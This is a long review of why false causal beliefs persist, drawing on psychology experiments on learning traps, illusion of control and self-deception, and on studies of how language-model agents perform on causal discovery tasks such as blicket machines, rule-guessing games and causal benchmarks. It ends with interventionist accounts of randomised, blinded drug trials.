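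The children might also have preferred complicated rules, whatever they saw. To check this, Liquin and Gopnik chose the evidence shown to 64 four- and five-year-olds and 70 adults. When participants saw all four types of block tested, 59% of the children and 43% of the adults gave the correct rule. When they saw only three types tested, as a cautious adult would, the figures were 16% and 6%. The evidence from three types fits the true rule and a one-feature rule equally well, so participants who chose the simpler rule had not misread their data.

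Exploring more helped the children discover the facts, but they gave up rewards to do so. In the study that compared them directly with adults, four- and five-year-olds finished with an average of 8.8 stickers, while adults finished with 11.2 stars. The children also didn't reliably apply the rule to blocks of a new colour, and they used what they had learned less efficiently than adults did.

Attention may matter as well as courage. Neuroscience News' *Young Kids Avoid One Learning Trap That Often Snares Adults* describes an eye-tracking study in which a new feature became important partway through the task. Adults were more likely than children to ignore it, and people who had focused most narrowly on the useful features beforehand were the most likely to miss the change. Children spread their attention more broadly, which made them less likely to miss the change but slowed their learning.

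### Watching someone who does otherwise

Seeing other people's choices might help someone escape a trap, even if she never sees the results. Hayes, Young and colleagues studied this with the bee task in *Overcoming Learning Traps Through Social Learning*. In the first of two experiments, 174 adults played for 64 trials. By the end, 32% were following a one-feature rule and 35% the correct one. They then watched another player, actually a computer program, approach some bees and avoid others, but they did not see the outcomes.

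Of the trapped participants who watched a player use the same rule they did, 93% kept it. Of those who watched a player use the correct rule, nearly 40% had adopted it by the end of another 64 trials. Participants who already knew the correct rule kept it even after watching someone use a worse one.

A second experiment, with 150 adults, showed that watching another player can help even when that player is wrong. Trapped participants watched someone whose false rule relied on the other relevant feature. For example, participants who avoided two-legged bees might see a player who avoided dotted bees and so approached two-legged, striped ones. About 30% then discovered the correct rule. Someone with a different false belief can help because she tests different actions, although each of these percentages comes from only about 25 trapped people.

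Other attempts to help trapped learners have been less successful. In *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?* (2024), observing another person's choices helped them in two of three experiments. In *How does social learning affect trapped learners?* (Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, 2025), it helped again, but most trapped learners stayed trapped. The main obstacle was working out the other person's rule. Learners who worked out that the other person was using the correct rule almost always adopted it, so distrust was not what kept the rest trapped.

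### Acting too often to notice

People can also miss the crucial comparison by acting all the time. Someone who takes a remedy whenever she feels ill never learns how she would have recovered without it. The psychologist Helena Matute tested this in 1996, using an outcome that participants could not influence. When Matute asked participants to obtain the outcome, they responded at nearly every opportunity and came to believe they had considerable control. When she asked them to find out how much control they had, they held back about half the time and judged much more accurately. In later work with Fernando Blanco and Miguel Vadillo, Matute found that people who chose to act more often tended to have a stronger illusion of control.

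Personal involvement isn't necessary for this kind of error. In a typical experiment that Ambuehl and colleagues describe, participants merely read about 120 patients:

| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the medicine | 80 | 20 |
| Did not take it | 16 | 4 |

The recovery rate is 80% in both rows, but the average participant concludes that the medicine works. People tend to link a common cause with a common outcome, and a rare cause with a rare outcome. According to a 2014 study by Yarritu and colleagues, people who act for themselves do not perceive a stronger effect than people who only observe.

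Part of this illusion may be reasonable caution about small samples. Samuel Gershman and Mina Cikara (2023) make this argument with a Bayesian model. In a simplified version, a reader starts with a weak expectation that half of patients recover, weighted as if she had already seen ten patients in each row. Her estimate is then (80 + 5)/110, or 77%, for treated patients and (16 + 5)/30, or 70%, for untreated patients. She sees a benefit of 7 percentage points because the smaller group moved her estimate less from 50%.

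If the table contained ten times as many patients in the same proportions, the apparent benefit would shrink to about 1 point, so in this case the illusion is only a result of slow learning. But a reader who always takes the medicine, and learns only from her own illnesses, never adds anything to the bottom row. Her estimate of the recovery rate without the medicine stays at 50%, while her estimate with it approaches 80%. She will keep believing in a benefit of about 30 points as long as she keeps taking it.

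Filling in the bottom row may not be enough either. Ng and colleagues (2026) gave people a similar medical scenario and found that many spontaneously assumed the untreated patients had stronger immunity or a milder illness. On that assumption, an effective medicine could produce equal recovery rates. The assumption may be wrong, but nothing in the table contradicts it. Ruling it out would require assigning the medicine at random.

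The term "illusion of control" originally had a slightly different meaning. In the 1970s Ellen Langer used it for situations such as throwing dice, where people act as though they can influence the result while knowing they can't. Ambuehl and colleagues think this behaviour probably has a different explanation from the medicine illusion. It is also weak evidence of false causal beliefs, since people would give the right answer if asked.

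### Do people think like the dieter?

Spiegler's dieter has all the data she needs, but she misinterprets them by assuming the causal chain Supplement→Symptom→Disease. The most direct test of this account is a 2025 experiment by Ambuehl and Huang, which Ambuehl and colleagues summarise in their survey.

Ambuehl and Huang proved that the chain is the only causal graph that could lead someone in the dieter's position to believe that she can affect the disease. If she uses the chain to interpret her data, she must also believe that the supplement makes no difference once the symptom is held fixed. Participants' beliefs violated this prediction. Uncertainty about the structure does not explain the violation, because their beliefs did not fit any weighted mixture of graphs either.

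Spiegler's theory did better at predicting what people would do. When the experimenters changed the probabilities so that participants would act more often in personal equilibrium, participants did act more often, but the increase was much smaller than predicted. People may choose partly at random, which would weaken any such effect. The results suggest that actions and beliefs do influence each other, but that people don't fit one graph to their data as consistently as the dieter does.

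Other experimenters have tried to give people a wrong model. Kendall and Charles (2022) showed participants a table of data with an interpretation that suggested either a chain or a collider, and found that the interpretation could bias their choices. But every interpretation ended by recommending which action to choose more often, and the recommendation had similar effects without any causal story. The experiment therefore shows that people take advice, but it is weaker evidence that they adopt the causal structure behind it. In a 2023 experiment by Barron and Fries, other people's interpretations of ten data points swayed participants' predictions even when participants knew that those people had an incentive to mislead them.

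People are quite good at rejecting a wrong model if they have an alternative and can consult the data. Ambuehl and Thysen (2024) showed participants pairs of causal models that recommended different investments. Participants could look at up to 18 charts of correlations among four variables and had to work out for themselves which charts would test the models. Three-fifths consistently discarded the wrong models. Tripling the stakes, to as much as $90 in some cases, made no difference, so those who failed seem to have lacked skill rather than motivation. Many people in the dieter's position might therefore find their mistake if somebody proposed the true structure and gave them a reason to compare it with their own.

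Finding a structure without such help is harder, especially for people who can't intervene. In a 2004 experiment by Lagnado and Sloman, participants watched a three-variable system for 50 trials and did no better than chance at picking its structure from five options. When Coenen and colleagues (2015) let people intervene freely, they chose the correct structure from two options 87% of the time. The two tasks differ in other ways, but Ambuehl and colleagues report that people generally learn structure better when they can intervene. Poor learning from observation isn't evidence that any particular false belief is stable.

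Even people who intervene may not consider all the possibilities. Just four variables can be connected in 543 different causal graphs without cycles. In *Formalizing Neurath's Ship* (2017), Neil Bramley and colleagues argue that people keep only one graph in mind and change it a link or so at a time. The title refers to the philosopher Otto Neurath's comparison of scientists to sailors rebuilding their ship plank by plank at sea. In the experiments, participants intervened on small causal systems and updated their judgments as they went. Their successive judgments were more alike than an ideal learner's would have been.

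A 2017 experiment by Gershman does not fit this picture. Participants learned how a cue and its context affected an outcome, then made predictions about new combinations of the two. A model of a learner who spreads her belief over several causal structures matched their predictions better than a model of a learner who commits to a single structure.

A learner who revises her causal graph one link at a time learns slowly, and where she ends up depends on where she started, but she need not get stuck on a false belief. The dieter could reach the truth by reversing one arrow, from Symptom→Disease to Disease→Symptom. She would find that correction easily if she checked her graph against all her records.

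### Self-deception with a motive

These people can hold their false beliefs without wanting them to be true. Philosophers usually mean something narrower by self-deception. On Donald Davidson's account, a self-deceiver has good reason to believe an unwelcome truth, and this leads him to make himself believe the opposite. On Alfred Mele's account, a person can deceive herself without intending to. It is enough that a desire biases how she treats the evidence, that this bias produces a false belief, and that the evidence she has favours the truth.

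The psychologists George Quattrone and Amos Tversky looked for motivated self-deception in a 1984 experiment. Students held an arm in very cold water for as long as they could bear, exercised, and then repeated the cold-water test. Before the second test, the experimenters told some students that people with healthy hearts tolerate the cold for longer after exercise, and told others the reverse. Most students then held out for a longer or shorter time, whichever suggested a healthy heart. Most of them denied having tried to, and those who denied it were more likely to conclude that their hearts were healthy.

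They mistakenly treated an intervention as an observation. Suppose half of all people have healthy hearts, and 70% of those people can naturally bear the cold for a long time, compared with 30% of everyone else. A person who lasts a long time without trying to influence the result has a 70% chance of having a healthy heart. But if she forces herself to last, her chance stays at 50%.

In *Self-deception requires vagueness*, Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010) asked when people can mistake their own deliberate action for a mere observation. In four experiments, participants tracked a dot on a screen as quickly as they could. The experimenters told some that speed was a sign of above-average intelligence, and others that it was a sign of below-average intelligence. Participants deceived themselves when the experimenters described their performance vaguely, but not when the experimenters gave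 precise values. Sloman and colleagues conclude that people need some imprecision to make this mistake. The experiments show that a wish can distort causal reasoning, but not that the resulting belief lasts.

Mele's conditions help to separate this kind of error from those in the formal models:

| Case | Does she want the belief to be true? | Does her own evidence favour the truth? |
|---|---|---|
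| Tribe that prays before dawn | no | no |
| Beekeeper who avoids all two-legged bees | no | no |
| Dieter with complete records | not necessarily | yes |
| Person who forces herself to endure the cold | yes | yes |

Only the last case is clearly self-deception in Mele's sense. The tribe and the beekeeper would be better off if their beliefs were false, since the tribe could stop praying and the beekeeper could collect more honey. The Pavlovics use "self-deception" to mean only that a model and a process have come to support each other, which requires no motive.

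The distinction also affects which remedies might work. Precise feedback was enough to stop people deceiving themselves about their speed, but it would not help the beekeeper, who already knows she earns exactly zero from each bee she avoids.

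## How AI systems test causal beliefs

Pavlovic and Pavlovic began by asking whether artificial reasoners could protect people from false causal beliefs. Researchers have since given language models the kind of task psychologists give people, in which the subject can experiment on a small system whose causes are unknown.

An agent may get such a task wrong because it never ran the test that would have exposed its mistake, because it had the data it needed but analysed them poorly, or because it settled on a false but self-confirming model. The experiments contain plenty of evidence of missing tests and poor analysis, but none demonstrates a stable self-confirming model.

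### Mistaking an action for evidence

One simple way to turn a text predictor into an agent is to have it carry out whatever action it predicts an expert would take. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) showed that this can lead to an error they call self-delusion.

A simple example is a game with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records leave out what the expert knew.

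When the model has to play, it opens each box with probability 50%, because the expert opened each box half the time. But in the records, opening box 1 was perfect evidence that the prize was in box 1. If the model treats its own choice as the same kind of evidence, it will be certain of finding the prize whichever box it picks, when it should assign a probability of only 50%.

Write θ for the box with the prize, a for the box opened and o for what is inside. The two ways of updating are

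P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a),

where ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. Suppose the model opens box 1 and finds a frog. The second formula correctly says that the prize is in box 2. The first gives 0/0, because an expert never finds a frog.

The first formula does give an answer if we add some noise. Suppose the better box contains a prize in 75% of rounds and the other box in 25%, and the expert picks the better box 90% of the time. After the model opens box 1, the two formulas give these probabilities that box 1 is the better one:

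| | Own action as evidence | Own action as intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Before looking inside | 90% | 50% |
| After finding a prize | 96% | 75% |
| After finding a frog | 75% | 25% |

For the frog, the first formula compares 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.1125 for box 1 with 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.0375 for box 2. The second formula omits the factors 0.9 and 0.1. They belong in the calculation when an expert acts, because the expert's choice depends on which box is better. Since the model's choice doesn't depend on that, do(a) removes the arrow from θ to the action, along with those two factors.

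A model that makes this mistake is more confident in box 1 after finding a frog there than it was before opening any box. It multiplies the odds in favour of box 1 by nine because it chose that box, then divides them by only three because it found the frog. It will open box 1 again with 70% probability, compared with 30% for a model that treats its choice as an intervention.

Ortega and colleagues simulated a similar game with five slot-machine arms. The best arm paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. They published three 20-round runs for each way of updating. When the model treated its actions as evidence, it found the best arm in one run and got stuck on bad arms in the other two. In one of those two, it pulled the same bad arm 19 times and won five times. When the model treated its actions as interventions, it was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of each run.

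The stuck model predicts that it will win 75% of the time, but it wins about 25% of the time. These data contradict its belief, so the belief is false but not self-confirming. The model fails to learn from the data because it gives too much weight to its own choices.

One has to know the causal structure to apply the second formula. If opening a box put the prize inside it, the model would be right to treat its choice as evidence. Ortega and colleagues also describe a way to train a model to update correctly without giving it the formula. The model acts, an expert then reveals what the right action would have been, and training adjusts the model towards that action. This method requires an expert to be present throughout, and Ortega and colleagues leave open how to do it using only recordings.

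### Learning from one's own results

The 2021 paper illustrated the problem for language models with an imaginary conversation in which a fast-food ordering system keeps forgetting a customer's correction. It didn't measure how often real systems make this mistake, but it warned that if a model's own text ends up in its training data, retraining will confirm the model's delusions. Pavlovic has a similar worry about machines that accidentally learn from themselves.

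Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, found that retraining a model on its own actions can have the opposite effect. They trained a small network on recordings of experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. The correct positions of ten switches never changed, but the other five were different each time, and only the experts knew them. The network learned to predict success after any move on those five switches. The researchers then retrained it on its own attempts, with the failures marked. The divergence between its predictions of success and the truth fell from 1.39 to 0.18, and it largely stopped predicting success. It opened the lock about as often as before (16% of the time before retraining and 17% after) because it still lacked the code.

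These findings are compatible because the padlock network's new data included the results of its actions, which could correct its beliefs. A model that learns only from its own unchecked statements gets no such correction.

Douglas and colleagues also describe an agent that is wrong about its own future behaviour. In their example, a player chooses diamonds or hearts three times. Three diamonds always win, a first choice of hearts wins half the time whatever follows, and everything else loses. A model learns from players who choose at random. Two-thirds of the winners began with hearts, so a model that imitates winners will do the same two-thirds of the time. Hearts were the better start for random players, who usually failed to follow a first diamond with two more. But diamonds are the better start for the model, which would always choose two more because every winner who began with diamonds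 did.

Each time we retrain the model on its own winning games, the odds that it begins with diamonds double, from 1:2 to 1:1, then 2:1, 4:1 and so on. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this retraining leads to an optimal policy in any game that has finitely many states and moves and ends in a win or a loss. The theorem assumes that the original policy takes every available action with positive probability. If the model never began with diamonds, its training data would contain no winning games that began that way, so it could not learn to do so.

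Many developers now train language models on the models' own outputs, for example by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training. Douglas and colleagues suggest that this reduces both errors, but they tested only small networks on simple games. The 2021 result is therefore best read as describing what goes wrong when an agent imitates without feedback. It doesn't show how current agents, which have had a great deal of feedback, handle causal questions.

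### The blicket machine

Developmental psychologists devised the blicket task around 2000 to study causal learning in children. A machine lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are placed on it. Any one blicket lights the machine under an OR rule, while an AND rule requires all of them at once. The learner tries different combinations and then says which objects are blickets and which rule applies.

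With four objects there are 16 possible sets of blickets and two possible rules, so there are 32 hypotheses. Suppose two of the objects are blickets. Under an OR rule, testing each object alone identifies them. Under an AND rule, none of those four tests lights the machine, but the learner can then test each group of three. The machine stays dark exactly when the object left out is a blicket. Eight tests are therefore enough under either rule.

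In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave this version of the task to 306 adults and six language models. A third of the adults chose their own tests, as did the models, which had 24 trials with each rule. The table shows how often each group identified both the blickets and the rule.

| | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults choosing their own tests | 67% | 94% |
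| GPT-5 | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | 63% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 79% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 33% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 25% | 75% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 4% | 46% |

Every model did worse with the AND rule, as people did, but GPT-5 did better than the average adult with either rule. Samiei and colleagues defined the "top" human participants as those who made no mistakes, so no model could have beaten them on accuracy. They emphasise that even strong models generally fell short of this group on the AND rule. In successful AND trials, GPT-5 used an average of 10.4 tests and adults used 11.2. These accuracy figures don't show whether wrong answers came from stopping too early or from misreading the results.

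The other adults' results show how much it matters to see the outcomes of one's own tests. Under the AND rule, 69% of those who ran their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched somebody else's. A third group proposed tests but saw the outcomes of another person's tests, and only 12% identified the right objects.

### Looking for a "no"

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and asked them to discover the rule by proposing other triples. The rule was that the numbers increase. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" may test 8, 10, 12 and hear that it fits. Every triple that fits her guess also fits the true rule, so such tests can never prove her wrong. To find her mistake, she has to try a triple her guess rules out, such as 1, 2, 3.

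*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 model set-ups on 80 games of this kind each. The set-ups were GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Pro, QwQ-32B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, and three sizes of Qwen3, each with extended reasoning on and off. In each game, the model had 45 turns to guess a rule and propose a triple. Success rates ranged from 6% for the smallest Qwen3 without extended reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All of the models tended to choose tests that fitted their current guess. Only about one in eight tests by the largest Qwen3 with extended reasoning did not fit its guess.

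The researchers then tried two techniques that help people. In "think in opposites", they told the model to take a property of its last triple and test a triple with the opposite property. In "dual goal", they asked it to find two rules, one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't. For the six set-ups with extended reasoning, average success rose from 42% to 55% with "think in opposites" and to 57% with "dual goal". For the other five, it rose from 19% to 25% with "think in opposites" but fell to 13% with "dual goal".

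The results were similar in the blicket task, with four or eight objects and some more complicated rules. Thinking in opposites raised average success from 52% to 62% for models with extended reasoning, but did not change the average for the others. Jhaveri and colleagues also trained Qwen3 models on their own "opposites" games with number rules. These models then did better at the blicket task without the prompt, though not as well as models that received it.

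This is good evidence that some models don't look for results that would disprove their guesses, and that they get fewer answers right as a result. But it can't be the whole explanation for their errors, because extended reasoning raised the largest Qwen3's success from 33% to 41% even though it made the model less likely to test against its guess. Testing a triple that fits the guess isn't always a mistake either, since the triple may still get a "no" if the true rule is narrower than the guess.

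If an agent's guess were too narrow and it proposed only triples that fit the guess, it would have a self-confirming model in the strict sense. But every AI model in the study sometimes proposed triples that didn't fit its guess, so a preference for triples that fit doesn't by itself show that any of them had a self-confirming model in this sense.

### Buying evidence

*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, November 2026) tested much newer models and recorded how they reached their answers. It covered 13 model versions, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.8 Max, in 6,727 simulated investigations. Each agent had a budget for buying data about a population and had to find the direct causes of one outcome. It could buy cheap observations or more expensive experiments that set one or more variables. The variables had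 meaningless names, so the agent couldn't rely on what it had read about the world.

The main difficulty is telling direct causes from indirect ones. Coffee, for example, might affect sleep only through phone use. The agent has to vary one variable while holding the others fixed, which Liu and colleagues call a controlled experiment. Many agents rarely ran one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran none in 15 attempts, even when the researchers showed it the true causal graph and asked it only to measure the effects.

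Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much better when somebody else had designed the experiments. Given data from controlled experiments, it identified exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 systems. When the experiments on those systems left the other variables free, it did so in 9 of 15.

The researchers traced each error to the first step that went wrong. They concluded that 94% of errors in systems with linear effects, and 85% in systems with nonlinear ones, arose before the agent had adequate experimental evidence. But this counts only evidence from experiments. Because no hidden variables were at work, an agent could also have found the answer by a suitable regression on the observations it had bought. In an appendix, the researchers ran those regressions themselves and classified the errors in linear systems again:

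| Source of the error | Counting experiments only | Counting observations too |
|---|---|---|
| Never tested the variable | 62% | 19% |
| Tested it without holding the others fixed | 21% | 1% |
| Used too small a sample | 11% | 11% |
| Had the evidence but drew no correct answer from it | 2% | 65% |
| Unresolved for other reasons | 4% | 4% |

In the second column, most of the errors look like those of the dieter, whose records already contained the answer. The column assumes an analysis the agents never ran, so 65% is an upper limit. Still, 80% of the episodes with stored observations contained enough data to identify the causes. On five of the systems, a short program that ran the regression with the agents' default budget was right in all 300 of its trials. Agents from six models, with budgets at least as large, were right in 16 of 48 attempts on the same systems.

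More money made some agents more accurate without making them better experimenters. Multiplying the budget by 125 raised the share of exact answers in linear systems from 17% to 78%, but only 15% of the episodes with the largest budget contained a controlled experiment. The agent now tested every variable, and 81% of its remaining errors came from failing to hold the others fixed. Limiting how much data an agent could buy at once raised the share of exact answers from 21% to 64%, because it stopped agents from spending too much on a single test.

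Written instructions also helped. After receiving a five-step procedure, three models that had never run a controlled experiment began to run between 2.7 and 4.5 per investigation, and reached 87%, 73% and 40% accuracy. GPT-6 Astra ran controlled experiments without instructions and was right every time. Running them did not guarantee a correct conclusion, however, since two other models that did the same scored only 60% and 53%.

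Nearly 2,900 of the errors in linear systems came from one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the overall percentages mostly describe that model. Performance varied widely between models and didn't follow size or price. In a harder set of systems, Gemini 3.8 Flash got 91% right and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 36%. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score suggests that avoiding controlled experiments isn't an inherent weakness of language models.

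### Asking the model instead of the world

Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, argue that there is an inherent weakness, at least when a model has to judge a causal claim from a written list of correlations. Two lists may differ by only a few words and yet require opposite answers. Their theorem concerns predictors that score an answer by adding up fixed features of the text, each with a learned weight. Let B be the limit on the overall size of the weights, κ the limit on the size of the features, and 1 − δ the similarity of two cases. Then the scores of the two cases can differ by at most

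Bκ√(2δ).

If B = 10, κ = 1 and δ = 0.0002, the largest possible difference is 0.2. A difference of 1 would require B = 50, or B = 500 if the cases were a hundred times closer (δ = 0.000002). The paper argues that δ shrinks roughly with the square of the number of variables, so larger causal graphs need larger weights.

The inequality is correct, but it applies to language models only if training barely changes their features and keeps the weights below a fixed limit. The paper assumes both conditions hold during fine-tuning, and it treats learning from examples in a prompt as approximately the same kind of prediction.

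The paper's main illustration, which contrasts a chain, V₁→V₂→V₃, with a fork, V₁←V₂→V₃, also doesn't fit. The two are Markov equivalent, so no method can distinguish them from correlations, but the paper describes them as distinguishable that way.

One proposed way to escape a self-confirming causal model is to have a language model suggest several candidate graphs and then answer simple questions such as "Does V₃ change if we set V₁?" A separate program chooses the questions and updates the probability of each graph by Bayes' rule. On an existing benchmark with up to six variables, this method raised GLM-5.1's score from 34 to 93 out of 100 and the much older LLaMA-7B's from 27 to 73. The reported gains over fine-tuned models are also large on a new benchmark with up to 24 variables, but the correct answer to every question in that benchmark is "no", so a program that always said "no" would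 get full marks.

The word "interventional" in the title is misleading, because the language model answers every question from the same written description and nobody intervenes on anything. Answering these questions may help the model reason about evidence it already has, but it adds no new evidence about the world.

The convergence proof assumes that the true graph is among the candidates, that some question separates it from each of the others, and that the model answers correctly more than half the time. It also assumes that errors are independent, which is unlikely if the model has misunderstood the description. Suppose the program assumes a 10% error rate and has two equally likely graphs left. Each answer multiplies the odds of the graph it supports by nine, so if a single misunderstanding leads to three wrong answers in a row, the program will favour the false graph by 729 to 1. Asking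 the same model more questions would probably make the program even more confident in the false graph. This follows from the update rule, though the paper doesn't report such a case.

### Why nobody has found a self-confirming model

A false belief about an untried action lasts most easily when the agent is already doing well. *CausalGame* (2026) comes closer to that situation than the other tests, because agents have to keep a simulated population alive while hidden causes, biased samples and faulty measurements distort what they see. The paper tested 30 models and found that all the leading ones fell well short of the best possible survival rate of about 82%. Agents that achieved high survival often failed to identify the hidden mechanism. Their success didn't test their causal beliefs, just as the sleep app's perfect score on phone-free nights didn't test its beliefs. To establish that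 such an agent had a self-confirming model, one would also have to show that it held a definite false belief, that its data agreed with that belief, and that it would have kept acting on it.

*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which an AI agent formed a false belief that agreed with all its data. The paper's agents, built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved the ordinary blicket task every time. In a harder version, the rule changed without warning after the machine had lit up a certain number of times, usually three. In 12 of 110 episodes with a three-light threshold, the basic agent triggered the change with its last successful test, then gave an answer that was wrong but matched everything it had seen.

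The agents kept these beliefs only because the episode ended before another test of the same combination could contradict them. In the study's main comparison, no agent that saw evidence after the change gave the old answer. When the new rule was hard, the basic agent still got it wrong in 8 of 30 such episodes, each time by naming all five objects as blickets. It had noticed the change but could not work out the new rule.

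Alderete and colleagues also tried a version in which the order of the objects mattered, although the instructions mentioned only AND and OR rules. The basic agent solved it 20% of the time. The same objects sometimes lit the machine and sometimes didn't, so the agent could have learned from its data that its list of hypotheses was incomplete. This resembles Spiegler's cases of wrong structure more than the example of the praying tribe.

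A theory of how language-model agents get stuck also emphasises faulty reasoning. *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning* (2025) measures an agent's distance from the truth by −log b(s*), where b(s*) is the probability the agent gives to the true state. The measure is zero when the agent is certain of the truth and about 2.3 when it gives the truth a 10% chance. The theory assumes that the further an agent's beliefs are from the truth, the larger its errors in updating them, and uses this assumption to define a "belief trap region". An agent in this region could keep receiving informative data but fail to use them.

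Most of these tasks also lack the kind of false belief that trapped the beekeepers, one that made testing it look like a bad choice. In the blicket and rule-guessing tasks, an agent loses nothing by testing an object or a triple that turns out not to work. In *Causal Discovery Bench*, experiments cost money, but the price doesn't depend on what the agent expects to find. To look for a stable self-confirming model, an experimenter would have to give agents something like the bee task, reward them for honey instead of knowledge, and run the task long enough to see whether they ever went back to the safe bees.

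## Whether an investigator's own model can be kept out of the experiment

Pavlovic and Pavlovic conclude that all causal cognition is subjective if self-confirmation implies subjectivity and if nobody can eliminate models as causes of what those models describe. Whether these conditions hold depends on what "subjective" means and on how far experimenters can stop their beliefs from affecting their results.

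### Three senses of "objective"

A causal claim can be objective in at least three senses:

- *Independent truth*: the claim is true or false whatever anyone believes about it.
- *Agreement*: investigators who start with different beliefs end up with the same verdict on the claim.
- *Independent method*: belief in the claim has no influence on the process that produces the evidence for it.

A claim can be objective in one sense and not in another. Everyone in the praying tribe agrees that the sun needs their prayers, but they are wrong. A lucky guess may be true even though nobody has tested it.

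The fixed-point theorem applies to processes that respond to the model in use, so it threatens independent method. It also threatens agreement when a process has several self-confirming models. For example, newspapers in two identical towns could print different forecasts of a petrol shortage and both be right. The theorem leaves independent truth intact, at least for causal claims. The newspaper's forecast affects whether the stations run dry, but the editor's beliefs about drivers don't affect how they would react to each possible forecast.

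Off-path errors and wrong causal structures mainly threaten agreement, because people who start with different beliefs may never converge. To describe these as errors, we have to assume a truth independent of anyone's beliefs, since we can call the tribe mistaken only if there is a fact about what would happen if it didn't pray one morning.

### What an intervention requires

The interventionist answer to the Pavlovics is that an experimenter only has to keep her beliefs from distorting a particular comparison, not remove them from the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists four conditions, from James Woodward's work, that a process I must meet to count as an intervention on X with respect to Y. In a drug trial, X is whether a patient takes the drug, Y is whether she recovers, and I is the procedure that decides who takes it.

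1. I alone determines X, overriding its usual causes.
2. I does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X.
3. Nothing that affects Y by a route that bypasses X is also a cause of I.
4. I leaves all other causes of Y as they were, except those on the path from I through X to Y.

A doctor who gives the drug to patients who look strong violates the third condition, even if she doesn't realise she is doing it. A procedure that lets patients know they are getting the drug may violate the second, because knowing this may itself help them recover.

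Acting freely is not enough to meet these conditions. Someone who checks the air pressure and then sets a barometer's needle to match it acts freely, but the needle's position will still correlate with storms. An intervention also doesn't require a human, since a natural event with the right causal history qualifies.

Randomisation is meant to secure the third condition, because neither the patient's health nor the doctor's hopes can affect a coin toss. It also secures the first if patients follow their assigned treatment. Blinding, which keeps patients and staff from knowing who got which treatment, is meant to secure the second. Replication by outsiders helps with influences the original team never thought of, such as a habit of encouraging some patients more than others or of reading unclear scans as showing what they hoped to see.

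None of the four conditions concerns why the experiment took place. A researcher may run a trial only because she believes the drug works, which makes her belief a cause of all the data. But if a coin flip determines who gets the drug, and nobody can tell the two groups apart, her belief affects both groups alike and cannot explain a difference between them. The same reasoning applies to the Pavlovics' example from quantum mechanics. An experimenter's model may determine which measurement she makes, but in the standard theory, the probabilities of that measurement's results don't depend on why she chose it.

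The argument does require something outside the system to intervene on it. Judea Pearl has written that causality disappears in a model of the whole universe because "the manipulator and the manipulated lose their distinction". Other philosophers dispute this, since we can still calculate what the laws of physics imply for a different starting state. An ordinary trial meets the requirement either way, because much lies outside the system being studied, including the coin.

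### Separating a drug from belief in the drug

Suppose a drug has no effect of its own, but believing that they are taking an effective drug raises patients' recovery rate from 40% to 60%. In an open trial, where patients know what they are getting, about 60% of the treated group and 40% of the untreated group will recover. An investigator who believes in the drug can run this trial repeatedly, randomly assigning thousands of patients each time, and keep finding a benefit of about 20 percentage points. The results will match her prediction even though she wrongly attributes the benefit to the drug itself.

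In a blind trial, everyone takes an identical-looking pill and knows it has a 50% chance of being the drug. If being half-confident gives half the benefit, 50% of each group will recover, so the drug's supposed effect disappears.

Now suppose the drug does work, and adds 10 points whatever the patient believes. The blind trial will show recovery rates of 60% and 50%, which is the right difference. To measure the effect of belief as well, the investigator can randomise what patients are told separately from what they take:

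| | Told it is the drug | Told it is a dummy |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the drug | 70% | 50% |
| Takes a dummy pill | 60% | 40% |

An experiment can vary belief as well as the drug and measure the effect of each. Here, comparing the rows gives the drug's effect, 10 points, and comparing the columns gives the effect of belief, 20 points.

This design requires lying to half the patients. A more honest version assigns patients at random to one of two blind trials. A quarter of the pills are real in one trial and three-quarters in the other, and everybody knows the true odds for their own trial. On the same assumptions, 45% of patients on the dummy pill recover in the first trial and 55% in the second. Since the dummy pill has no effect of its own, the difference must come from what patients believe.

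Blinding makes belief equal in the two groups but doesn't remove it, which matters if belief changes how well the drug works. Suppose 80% of patients in the top left cell recover instead of 70%. The drug then adds 20 points for patients who are sure they are taking it and 10 points for those who are sure they are not. A blind trial might find 15 points, the effect on patients who think there is an even chance they took the drug. Patients with a prescription are sure they are taking it, so the trial's result needs adjusting before a doctor uses it.

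Blinding can also fail. Suppose the useless drug gives half of those who take it a dry mouth, which the dummy never does, and patients know this. Those with a dry mouth become certain that they have the drug. Those without one, in either group, lower their estimate of the chance that they have it from a half to a third. If the benefit of belief is proportional to confidence, about 53% of the drug group and 47% of the dummy group will recover. The useless drug seems to add nearly 7 points because its side effect makes patients more confident that they are taking it. A dummy that also causes a dry mouth would solve the problem, but the investigator has to suspect the problem before using one.

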